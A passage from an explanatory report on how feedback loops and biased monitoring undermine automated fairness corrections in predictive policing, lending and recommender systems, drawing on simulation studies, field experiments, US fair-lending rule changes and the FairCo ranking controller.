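- **Officers are equally likely to discover a given crime in either area.** Suppose the true rates are equal, but officers search harder in A and record crime on 15% of visits there and 10% in B. The filtered system will settle on a 60/40 split, just as a controller settles on the wrong gap when its monitor is biased.
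- **Residents report crime at its true rate.** The filter applies only to discovered incidents, so any bias in residents' reports remains.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if recorded incidents don't track true crime rates. Their model also doesn't account for patrols deterring crime. If patrols do deter crime, an area may look safe because police are there, and a system that responds by withdrawing them could bring the crime back.

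### When victims report unevenly

PredPol has said that it leaves arrests, drug offences and traffic stops out of its data. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether that is enough to prevent bias by simulating six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, based on a survey of about 10,000 residents. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of crime in the previous half-year ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

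The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of simulated crime reports. Each day it selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts. The simulation included no patrols, so every record came from a victim and the model's forecasts could not influence later data.

The forecasts were still badly distorted. In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims reported crimes, the model selected about a fifth as many hotspots as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% did, it selected 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot. A simpler model based on moving averages gave similar results.

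Ensign and colleagues' filter would have no effect here because there are no discovered incidents to discard. If two areas had equal crime, but one had Usaquén's reporting rate and the other had Kennedy's, the first would receive 13/41, or 32%, of the patrols instead of half.

Akpinar and colleagues tried another correction, dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hotspots in most districts close to the correct figure, but it often chose the wrong squares. Every square in a district gets the same adjustment, although reporting rates vary within the district. A monitor that counted hotspots by district would show the gap closing while patrols still often went to the wrong streets. A full correction would need reporting rates for hundreds of small areas, but surveys usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

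It is hard to predict which groups will receive too many patrols. In Bogotá, the district of Usaquén had the lowest crime-reporting rate and was among the wealthiest. In the United States, a 2012 government report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report a crime, according to *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the news site The Markup. These victims' reports could therefore bring extra patrols to their neighbourhoods even if police were unbiased.

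Police behaviour can also affect whether people report crimes, so public reports are part of the feedback loop too. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study from Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy policing discourages people from calling the police, recorded crime may fall even if actual crime does not.

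*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for such problems by comparing each area's reports with those from similar areas. The paper cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. Such a pattern could help a person decide where to investigate, but would be a poor input for a controller.

### Comparison with ordinary hot-spot policing

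Even a biased forecast might be fairer than the method it replaces. In traditional hot-spot policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers where those crimes cluster, which can create the same feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing using crime records from Baltimore.

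The researchers simulated PredPol's algorithm and two kinds of hot-spot map, one based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year. Each simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Detected crimes then joined the records used for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran each method 20 times in eight settings, which varied in the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the records included reports from the public as well as detected crimes, and whether they covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

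PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of patrols, and in six when they compared patrols relative to crime. But its results often worsened during the simulation:

| Settings (out of eight) in which the measure worsened | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
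|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of patrols across all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black–white gap in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Black–white gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The better method may therefore depend on how long a police force uses it. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial would favour PredPol and could miss this change.

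The direction of the disparity depended on the data. With data on aggravated assaults only, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With data on all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton were among those it over-policed most often. Lum and Isaac found the opposite for drug crime in Oakland. A controller designed only to move patrols away from Black neighbourhoods could have made the disparity in the all-crimes case larger.

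In some settings the racial gap narrowed, but Semsar and colleagues found that each time it was on its way to reversing. One group's neighbourhoods had more patrols at the start, while patrols were shifting towards the other group's. Anyone who looked only at the size of the gap could mistake this for a stable improvement, so a monitor should also record which group's neighbourhoods have more patrols. The researchers did not run the simulation for longer because changes in crime would have been hard to separate from the effect of feedback.

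The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes that patrols don't deter crime. It also gives every crime a 40% chance of being reported, whatever its type or neighbourhood, which leaves out the differences in reporting rates that Akpinar and colleagues identified. The results are therefore better evidence about how the methods compare than about which Baltimore neighbourhoods police patrol too heavily.

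### Rebalancing the training data

An alternative to filtering is to balance the groups in the training data. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate its data, on Baltimore crime locations and used it to place 60 patrols. They then replaced 30% of the training incidents with artificial ones divided equally among racial groups.

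| Training data | Detection rate, Black residents | Detection rate, white residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.44% | 6.70% | 0.51 |
| Rebalanced | 4.93% | 1.59% | 3.11 |

The gap in detection between the two groups was 3.3 percentage points both before and after the training data was balanced, but it changed direction. Detection rose by 1.5 points for the group that had been lower and fell by 5.1 points for the other. When the number of patrols is fixed, extra coverage in one area reduces coverage elsewhere, and balancing the training data does not control the size of that shift.

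This is weak evidence about how such corrections usually perform. Barman and Barman tested the correction on one year in one city, with a single random seed, and did not simulate repeated rounds of feedback. The paper also gives conflicting ratios for what appears to be the same uncorrected Baltimore case, including 0.084, 0.513 and 15,714. It reports 264 observations, but the experiments it lists add up to 88.

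### Evidence from real police forces

The best field experiment on racial bias in predictive policing ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by PredPol's algorithm or by a human analyst. The officers didn't know which they had received.

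The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days, across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the target areas (*p* = 0.40). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also chosen places with more crime. Arrests per crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

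This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more biased than the analysts' choices did. It is little evidence of whether either was fair because, as the researchers acknowledge, they could not tell whether arrests were already biased and had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest difference. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

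The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop in the data. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so extra records from one could influence the maps for both. A holdout has the same problem when it shares a model with the corrected cases. The experiment also targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, so the records depend less on where police patrol. The lack of a visible loop therefore does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which concerned drug crime.

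In some places, patrols may produce too few records to sustain a feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Pittsburgh experiment in which about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in chronic ones. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the programme focused on offences whose reporting was less likely to depend on police presence. Choosing such inputs limits the loop before any correction is needed.

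#### Where the forecasts fell

The Markup (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US cities and counties. In 20 of them, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four and most Latino residents in seven. The disparity in the forecasts is large, but without a measure of true crime, the analysis cannot show how much of it came from bias in the records.

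It also does not show that patrols followed the forecasts, which they would have to do for the forecasts to create a feedback loop in the data. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

The Markup compared 23,631 PredPol forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. Plainfield officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. Thirty-seven other police departments could not identify any arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023. Its customers were moving to SoundThinking's patrol-management platform. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

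#### Automatic correction in practice

None of these studies or investigations identifies a police force that uses automated bias correction. The closest case is an adjusted version of PredPol's algorithm that never reached the company's customers. In 2018, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the standard version would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The adjusted version they developed reduced this disparity but was somewhat less accurate.

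PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the study's correction because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company also did not give the study to the police forces that used its software, describing it as independent academic work.

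## Lending: when only approved borrowers reveal whether they repay

A lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves, much as police patrols discover crime only where they go. Residents also report crimes that no patrol saw, but a lender has no comparable reports about the people it rejected. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. Because rejected applicants have no repayment outcomes, the monitor can't detect wrongful rejections, and those cases are missing from the data for the next model.

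### A gap the monitor cannot see

The lender in the first section approved 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 70% of those in group B. It can observe only the first two rows of this table:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 56 | 42 |
| Approved and defaulted | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 14 | 18 |
| Rejected, and would have defaulted | 26 | 37 |

Suppose the monitor calculates equal opportunity from the cases with known outcomes. In those cases, the lender approved 56 of 56 good borrowers in group A and 42 of 42 in group B. Both rates would be 100% no matter how many good borrowers the lender had turned away, so the monitor shows no gap even though the true gap is 10 percentage points.

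Using the model's scores in place of the missing outcomes may not help. Suppose the model correctly estimates the average repayment chance of group A's rejected applicants as 35%, but underestimates group B's as 20% when it is 33%. The monitor then counts 11 missed borrowers in group B instead of 18 and calculates the group's rate as 42/53, or 79%. The reported gap between the groups is one point. The same error that leads the lender to reject good borrowers can therefore cause the monitor to undercount them.

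### How an old error survives retraining

Because of selective labels, the lender can correct some errors but not others. Suppose it requires a 70% chance of repayment, and its model gives people with a certain kind of job an 80% chance when the true figure is 60%. The lender approves them, sees 40% of them default, and corrects the estimate when it next retrains the model. Now suppose the model gives people with short credit histories a 60% chance when the true figure is 80%. The lender rejects them all, so its new data contain nothing to contradict the estimate.

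This problem is more likely to affect small groups because their estimated repayment rates vary more by chance. Suppose 75% of applicants with short credit histories repay in both groups, and the lender has made such loans to 400 people in group A and 50 in group B. The chance that fewer than 70% of these borrowers repay is about 1% in group A and 16% in group B. If the lender estimates each group's rate from these loans alone, it is much more likely to exclude group B by mistake, and it would then make no loans to that group that could correct the estimate.

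A controller that targets demographic parity would approve some of these people. But because it would lower the cut-off for the whole group, it would also approve applicants whom the model had correctly rejected.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Even a lender that knew every outcome could harm people by closing the gap. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In their credit simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. For someone with probability *p* of repaying,

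expected change = 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

The average change in points is zero when *p*, the borrower's chance of repaying, is two-thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

To find the effect on a whole group, the model multiplies the expected change at each score by the share of the group with that score and by their chance of approval, then adds up the results. Rejected applicants count as zero. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this total against the group's approval rate the outcome curve. As an illustration, suppose group B consists of five equal bands, and the lender approves the safest first:

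| Share of group B approved | Repayment chance in the last band added | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 40% | −7.5 |
| 100% | 20% | −28.5 |

The curve rises as long as each new borrower is more than two-thirds likely to repay, and then it falls.

If a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, so a lender that maximises profit would approve only 20% of group B. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful if it lowers the group's average score, and relatively harmful if the group does worse than under profit maximisation. In the example, approving 40% of group B is better for the group than maximising profit, approving 60% is relatively harmful and approving 80% is actively harmful.

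Liu and colleagues proved that profit maximisation never causes active harm if the lender's break-even repayment probability is above the borrower's. But a lender that earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, so it would profit from many loans that lower the borrower's expected score.

### When equal treatment helps or harms

Suppose group A's five bands have repayment chances of 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 50%. The profit-maximising lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If it must equalise approval rates, it chooses the most profitable common rate, which depends on the size of the groups:

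| Group B's share of applicants | Demographic parity: approved in A and B | Change in B's average score | Equal opportunity: approved in A and B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% and 80% | −7.5 | 80% and 74% | −3.9 |
| 30% | 40% and 40% | +12.0 | 53% and 40% | +12.0 |
| 70% | 20% and 20% | +10.5 | 29% and 20% | +10.5 |

When group B is small, the lender loses little by making risky loans to its members, so the lender raises group B's approval rate to match group A's, and group B's average score falls. When group B is large, the lender loses less by cutting group A's approvals instead. The last row is levelling down, because group B gets what it had under profit maximisation and group A gets fewer loans. The monitor would show a gap of zero on the chosen metric in every row.

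Liu and colleagues proved that both criteria can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, so neither is safer in general. Equal opportunity is safer if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted down, repayment rises linearly with the score, and approving everyone above the lower-scoring group's average would raise that average.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, whereas demographic parity doesn't if that group starts with the lower approval rate. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants in group B have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 5% chance. In group A, 60 of 100 have a 90% chance and the other 40 have a 60% chance. The profit-maximising lender approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A. It therefore approves 89% of the applicants in group B who would repay, but only 69% of those in group A.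 If the groups are the same size, the cheapest way to equalise these two shares is to cut group B's approval rate from 30% to 23%.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repayment, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the three policies lowered it. The scores and default rates are real, but the lending decisions and score changes are simulated.

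The case for a correction is stronger if the lender underestimates group B's chances of repayment. The lender then approves too few of the group's applicants to begin with, so a fairness criterion is more likely to move the group up the outcome curve than past its peak. Selective labels preserve this kind of error because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

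Liu and colleagues also suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the five-band example, the lender would approve 40% of group B if the loss stayed within that limit, regardless of its approval rate for group A. As a similar safeguard, a controller could stop lowering a threshold once the next borrower's expected score change turns negative. Both approaches require the lender to know how likely people below its current threshold are to repay.

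#### What one round leaves out

The model covers a single round of lending, so it leaves out changes in who applies and what happens when borrowers return with new scores. The many-step simulations described earlier are meant to capture these effects. Liu and colleagues chose one round partly because economic conditions may outweigh the effect of lending decisions over longer periods. They also assume that a rejection doesn't change a person's score, although a refused application can lower it slightly.

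The outcome is the group's average credit score, which can rise while many members' scores fall. In the five-band example, the best policy for the group approves people with a 70% chance of repaying, and 30% of these people default and lose 150 points each. Credit scores also don't measure the benefit of having the loan.

### Learning about the people below the cut-off

A lender can find out whether rejected applicants would repay only by approving some of them. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied what happens when a lender approves none of them. They imagined a new bank that needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay. It knows its applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank begins with a fixed cut-off, collects repayment data from the people above it, and trains a model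 to make its later decisions.

The simulations used samples of 10,000 scores and initial cut-offs between 500 and 800. When the bank started at 650 or higher, the rule it learned was essentially useless, and more data didn't help because all of it came from the same safe borrowers. With lower initial cut-offs, the learned rule could come close to the best possible profit. The useless rules still achieved demographic parity, so a monitor might report success. A rule that gives every applicant the same answer, for instance, has no gap in approval rates between groups.

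Starting with a lower cut-off only partly solves the problem, since any fixed cut-off leaves some people with no chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a lender whose first rule is too strict can keep that rule through any number of rounds of retraining if its learning method changes the rule only in response to errors among approved borrowers. If no approved borrower defaults, the method has no errors to respond to, and the people the rule rejects will never be approved. This is an extreme case, because real lenders do see defaults and their models may predict repayment reasonably well below the cut-off.

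#### How random approvals escape

If a lender approves a random small share of the applicants it would normally reject, as described in the section on long-run testing, everyone has some chance of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues call a rule that gives everyone such a chance an exploring policy. The lender could also do this without randomness, by approving every twentieth applicant it would normally reject.

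One of their policies approves everyone above the cut-off and gives people below it a chance that falls with their score. If *s* is the model's score, measured so that the cut-off is zero, then the chance of approval is

1 if *s* ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) if *s* < 0.

The chance of approval is 27% at a score of −1, about 5% at −3 and 0.7% at −5. When the lender retrains, it weights each borrower's outcome by one divided by that person's chance of approval. A borrower with a score of −3 counts as about 21 people, and one at −5 as about 149. The weights remove the bias in the data, but a single unusual borrower can distort the estimate.

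Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with fixed cut-offs on artificial data and on the COMPAS records, where the decision was whether to release someone. On the COMPAS data, fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first. After 100 rounds, the exploring policies had a higher total benefit, even including the losses from their experiments, and their demographic-parity gaps were consistently smaller. This was also a simulation, and it treated the COMPAS records as ground truth, although they probably have selective labels too.

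#### Who pays for the information

Defaults on randomly approved loans harm borrowers as well as the lender. With the score changes from Liu and colleagues' simulations, the 143 people in group B whom the lender approved at random in the earlier example would see their credit scores fall by an average of 76 points. Any benefit goes mostly to later applicants, whom the lender can judge more accurately. If the lender approves applicants at random only in group B, all the harm to borrowers from correcting its mistakes about this disadvantaged group falls on the group itself.

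Borrowers near the threshold lose less. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average, compared with 82.5 for someone with a 30% chance. Exploring mainly just below the threshold is therefore easier to defend, and it also covers the people whom a small change in the threshold would affect. But it reveals little about types of applicant whom the model scores far too low.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

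Lenders can avoid these losses by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the industry calls reject inference. These estimates are difficult to test because lenders don't normally know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used unusual data from Monedo, a lender where several of the researchers worked. Monedo had approved some small loans at random, so its records included borrowers whom it would normally have rejected.

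They trained models on the lender's ordinary data with several kinds of reject inference, then tested them on the random loans. The table gives the share of defaulters among the applicants each model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%:

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | Defaulters among those approved |
|---|---|
| Assume that all would default | 31.4% |
| Infer outcomes from credit-bureau scores | 25.1% |
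| Parcelling: assign defaults at an assumed rate in each score range | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Heckman method: model approval and default together | 23.8% |
| Reweight approved borrowers to resemble all applicants | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

The last method, which the researchers developed, infers outcomes for only a small, selected set of rejected applicants. Labelling all rejected applicants made the training data more representative but added so many wrong guesses that accuracy fell. Even the best method reduced defaults by less than two percentage points, and several were worse than ignoring the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve a scoring model.

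The best method also depends on how the lender made its past decisions. If it used only recorded information, a model can account for the difference between approved and rejected applicants. But if staff overrode the model for reasons they didn't record, two applicants who look identical in the data may differ in how likely they are to repay. Monedo's case is easier because its approvals were fully automated. In simulations, the Heckman method became the better choice once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions.

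#### Checking a model before using it

Selective labels were a bigger problem when the lender tried to predict how well a model would perform. In one simulation, a test on past borrowers predicted that about 1% of approved applicants would default, but 21% did. On Monedo's data, estimates of the default rate that ignored rejected applicants had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. A method called Bayesian evaluation reduced this to 1.3 points.

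Bayesian evaluation gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, using an existing score as the probability of default. It then calculates the chosen measure over both approved and rejected applicants, repeats this many times and averages the results. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that Bayesian evaluation would add $29 of profit to an average loan of $375, compared with $3 for the improved training method. Those amounts depend on assumed interest rates and losses.

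A fairness monitor could use the same method to estimate equal opportunity. The method was fairly robust to poor starting scores in tests, but those tests measured accuracy and profit, not gaps between protected groups. If the scores underestimate one group more than the other, the monitor would repeat the error from the start of this section and report a one-point gap instead of ten. Approving some applicants from both groups at random would reveal the error.

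The same problem affects searches for less discriminatory models, in which a lender trains many models and looks for one that predicts default about as well as its current model but produces a smaller gap between groups. As the fairness penalty on census data showed, greatly reducing the gap may reduce accuracy only slightly. But if the lender compares the models only on past borrowers, it may reject one that is better at judging the people it used to turn away.

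Monedo's random loans provide evidence from actual lending about reject inference and model testing. The evidence on delayed impact and exploration is weaker because it comes from proofs and simulations, some of which used real scores or court records. None of the three studies tested a controller that was adjusting a working lender's approvals.

### What US law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Setting a lower threshold for one race or sex treats applicants differently because of it, which lawyers call disparate treatment. If group B were defined by race or sex, a US lender would therefore ordinarily break the law by lowering the group's threshold, the simplest correction in this report, even to close a gap.

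Disparate impact, a different kind of claim, concerns a neutral rule, such as a minimum income, that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised such claims as the "effects test". A lender could defend a rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful alternative could meet that need as well. This gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models.

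The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate-impact test in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) contains no language about effects and that earlier regulators relied solely on legislative history. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which adds that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading.

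*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer-law organisation NCLC, says the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second case against it.

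#### Where disparate impact still matters

The CFPB's rule changes only how Regulation B interprets ECOA. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. But federal enforcement is shrinking. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims in August.

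States can set stricter standards. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that uses automated bias correction could face the same conflict if a state rule penalises a gap in outcomes between groups and federal law restricts how the lender may close it.

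#### What this means for a controller

Using another variable as a stand-in for group membership may not help. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes a comment in the proposal, which the CFPB later adopted unchanged. The comment prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait if the lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. Because this includes advantaging, it would seem to cover a controller that lowered the threshold in certain postcodes to approve more Black applicants.

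The law is less clear on corrections that use group membership only during training, such as reweighting past records or choosing among candidate models. The resulting model can apply the same rule to every applicant without knowing anyone's group. But the lender chose that rule partly for its effect on a protected group, so a challenger could argue that the lender intended to favour that group. A lender would need legal advice before automating either method.

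The CFPB also narrowed an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. For-profit lenders could previously reserve such a programme for people who shared a trait such as race. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the new rule prohibits them from restricting programmes by certain protected traits. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists these traits as race, colour, national origin and sex.

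A monitor that only measures gaps doesn't change anyone's decision, so it avoids the problem of disparate treatment. But outsiders will have less data to check its results against, because in May 2026 the CFPB removed prices, reasons for denial, and detailed racial and ethnic categories from what small-business lenders must report.

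## Recommender systems: when exposure produces the clicks

Unlike a lender, which knows which applicants it rejected, the operator of a news site or video platform often can't tell whether a user disliked an item or never saw it, because neither produces a click. Users look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so items that a recommender system ranks highly collect more clicks. If the system treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it keeps ranking the same items highly.

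### How two equally good items drift apart

Suppose a site lists two articles, and half of all readers would click on each one if they saw it. Every reader looks at the first position, and 63% look at the second. These figures come from 1 / log₂(position + 1), a formula common in ranking research. The site ranks the articles by clicks so far and breaks ties at random.

Once article A takes the lead by chance, it gets about 50 clicks from every 100 readers, and B gets about 32. After 1,000 readers, A has roughly 500 clicks and B has 315. B can overtake A early on, but if A is ever five clicks ahead, the chance that B will draw level again is about 2%. A's share of new clicks then stays at about 61%, so collecting more data just makes the evidence that A is better look stronger.

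In this example, B keeps a steady minority of the clicks because many readers still look at the second position. In a list of 20 articles, only 23% of readers would look at the last one. New items start with no clicks and have to compete with established ones. This is one reason Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that recommender systems "tend naturally towards unfairness".

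### FairCo: a controller for exposure

Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, designed a controller called FairCo to counter this loop. It begins by estimating each item's relevance, meaning the share of users who would want it:

estimated relevance = sum of (click / chance that the user saw the item) / number of users.

A's 500 clicks count as 500, and B's 315 count as 315 / 0.63, which is also 500. Both articles get the correct estimate of 50%. The exploring lender weighted its borrowers the same way. Morik and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average for any sequence of rankings, as long as every item has some chance of being seen and the system knows that chance. If only 40% of readers look at the second position while the system assumes 63%, B gets 200 clicks and an estimated relevance of 32%, and more readers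 would not correct the error.

Accurate estimates can still produce an unfair ranking. In an example from the paper, a site has ten right-leaning articles that 51% of readers want and ten left-leaning ones that the other 49% want. Ranking by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles first. With the formula above, readers would see the average right-leaning article 45% of the time and the average left-leaning one 25% of the time, so a two-point gap in relevance becomes a 20-point gap in exposure.

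#### The error term

FairCo tries to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, which Morik and colleagues define as the average relevance of its items. After each user, it divides each group's exposure by its merit and adds the result to a running total. It then ranks items by

score = estimated relevance + λ × error,

where the error is how far the item's group has fallen behind the best-treated group in that total, and λ is the controller's gain. The best-treated group has an error of zero.

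The table shows two articles, A and B, each in its own group. A has a known relevance of 0.51 and B of 0.49, and the gain is 0.01. A's score is always 0.51.

| Reader | B's error | B's score | Article in first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4900 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.4967 | A |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.5035 | A |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.5102 | B |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.5022 | A |
| 6 | 1.89 | 0.5089 | A |
| 7 | 2.56 | 0.5156 | B |

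In the long run, A appears first for about 54% of readers. Readers then see A 83% of the time and B 80% of the time, a ratio of about 51 to 49.

#### Why it converges

Morik and colleagues proved that, for any positive gain λ and however unfair the earlier rankings were, the average gap in exposure relative to merit falls towards zero at a rate of one over the number of users. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once λ times the error exceeds 1, all items from the group that is behind rank above those from the other group, and the deficit stops growing. The total deficit therefore stays below a fixed limit, so the average per user shrinks as the number of users grows.

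Unlike the controllers in the section on choosing a correction, FairCo doesn't become unstable when its gain is too high. It can only move a group as far as the top of the list, so a high gain makes the groups swap places more abruptly but doesn't make the swings grow. The theorem assumes that the merit estimates have settled and that moving the neglected group to the top reduces its deficit. The second assumption can fail when even the bottom of the list provides plenty of exposure.

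The guarantee covers total exposure over time, so a publisher can recover tomorrow what it lost today, but an old news article can't. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that some uses, such as lists of job candidates, may require each ranking to be fair on its own.

#### Results with simulated users

Morik and colleagues tested FairCo on 30 news articles with real ratings of political leaning and simulated readers. Correcting the click counts fixed the relevance estimates but left the ranking almost as unfair as ranking by raw clicks. FairCo reduced unfairness substantially, with a small loss in ranking quality. In another test, the first readers were all right-leaning, then an equal number were all left-leaning, and the rest were balanced. Ranking by raw clicks was the most sensitive to the initial group of right-leaning readers, while FairCo kept unfairness low however large that group was.

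The second dataset contained film ratings, with five production companies as the groups. FairCo again controlled whichever measure it targeted, exposure or clicks relative to merit. But targeting clicks could make exposure less fair, so here too the operator has to choose which measure to target.

FairCo is the clearest case of a controller designed to stabilise fairness, because it comes with a proof that the measured gap will close. Like any controller, though, it depends on an accurate monitor. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) calculates how prejudice in users' clicks shifts the target exposure. If two articles are equally relevant but readers click on B half as often because of who wrote it, FairCo records merits of 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Even in second position, B has more exposure per unit of merit (0.63 / 0.25 = 2.5) than A has in first (1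 / 0.50 = 2). FairCo would therefore keep A first for every reader while still measuring B as overexposed.

### Connection recommendations: equal exposure, unequal networks

On a social network, people are both the users and the items being recommended. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues (2022) simulated a "People you may know" feature with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. Members with larger networks looked at recommendations more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. Similarity and shared connections also made a new connection more likely.

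Majority members started with on average 30% more connections than minority members, and after 2,500 steps without a correction they had 60% more. The first correction, which required equal exposure for both groups in every list, cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership. A monitor of exposure would have shown success, but the difference in network size kept growing, though more slowly. Minority members ended with about two more connections each than without the correction.

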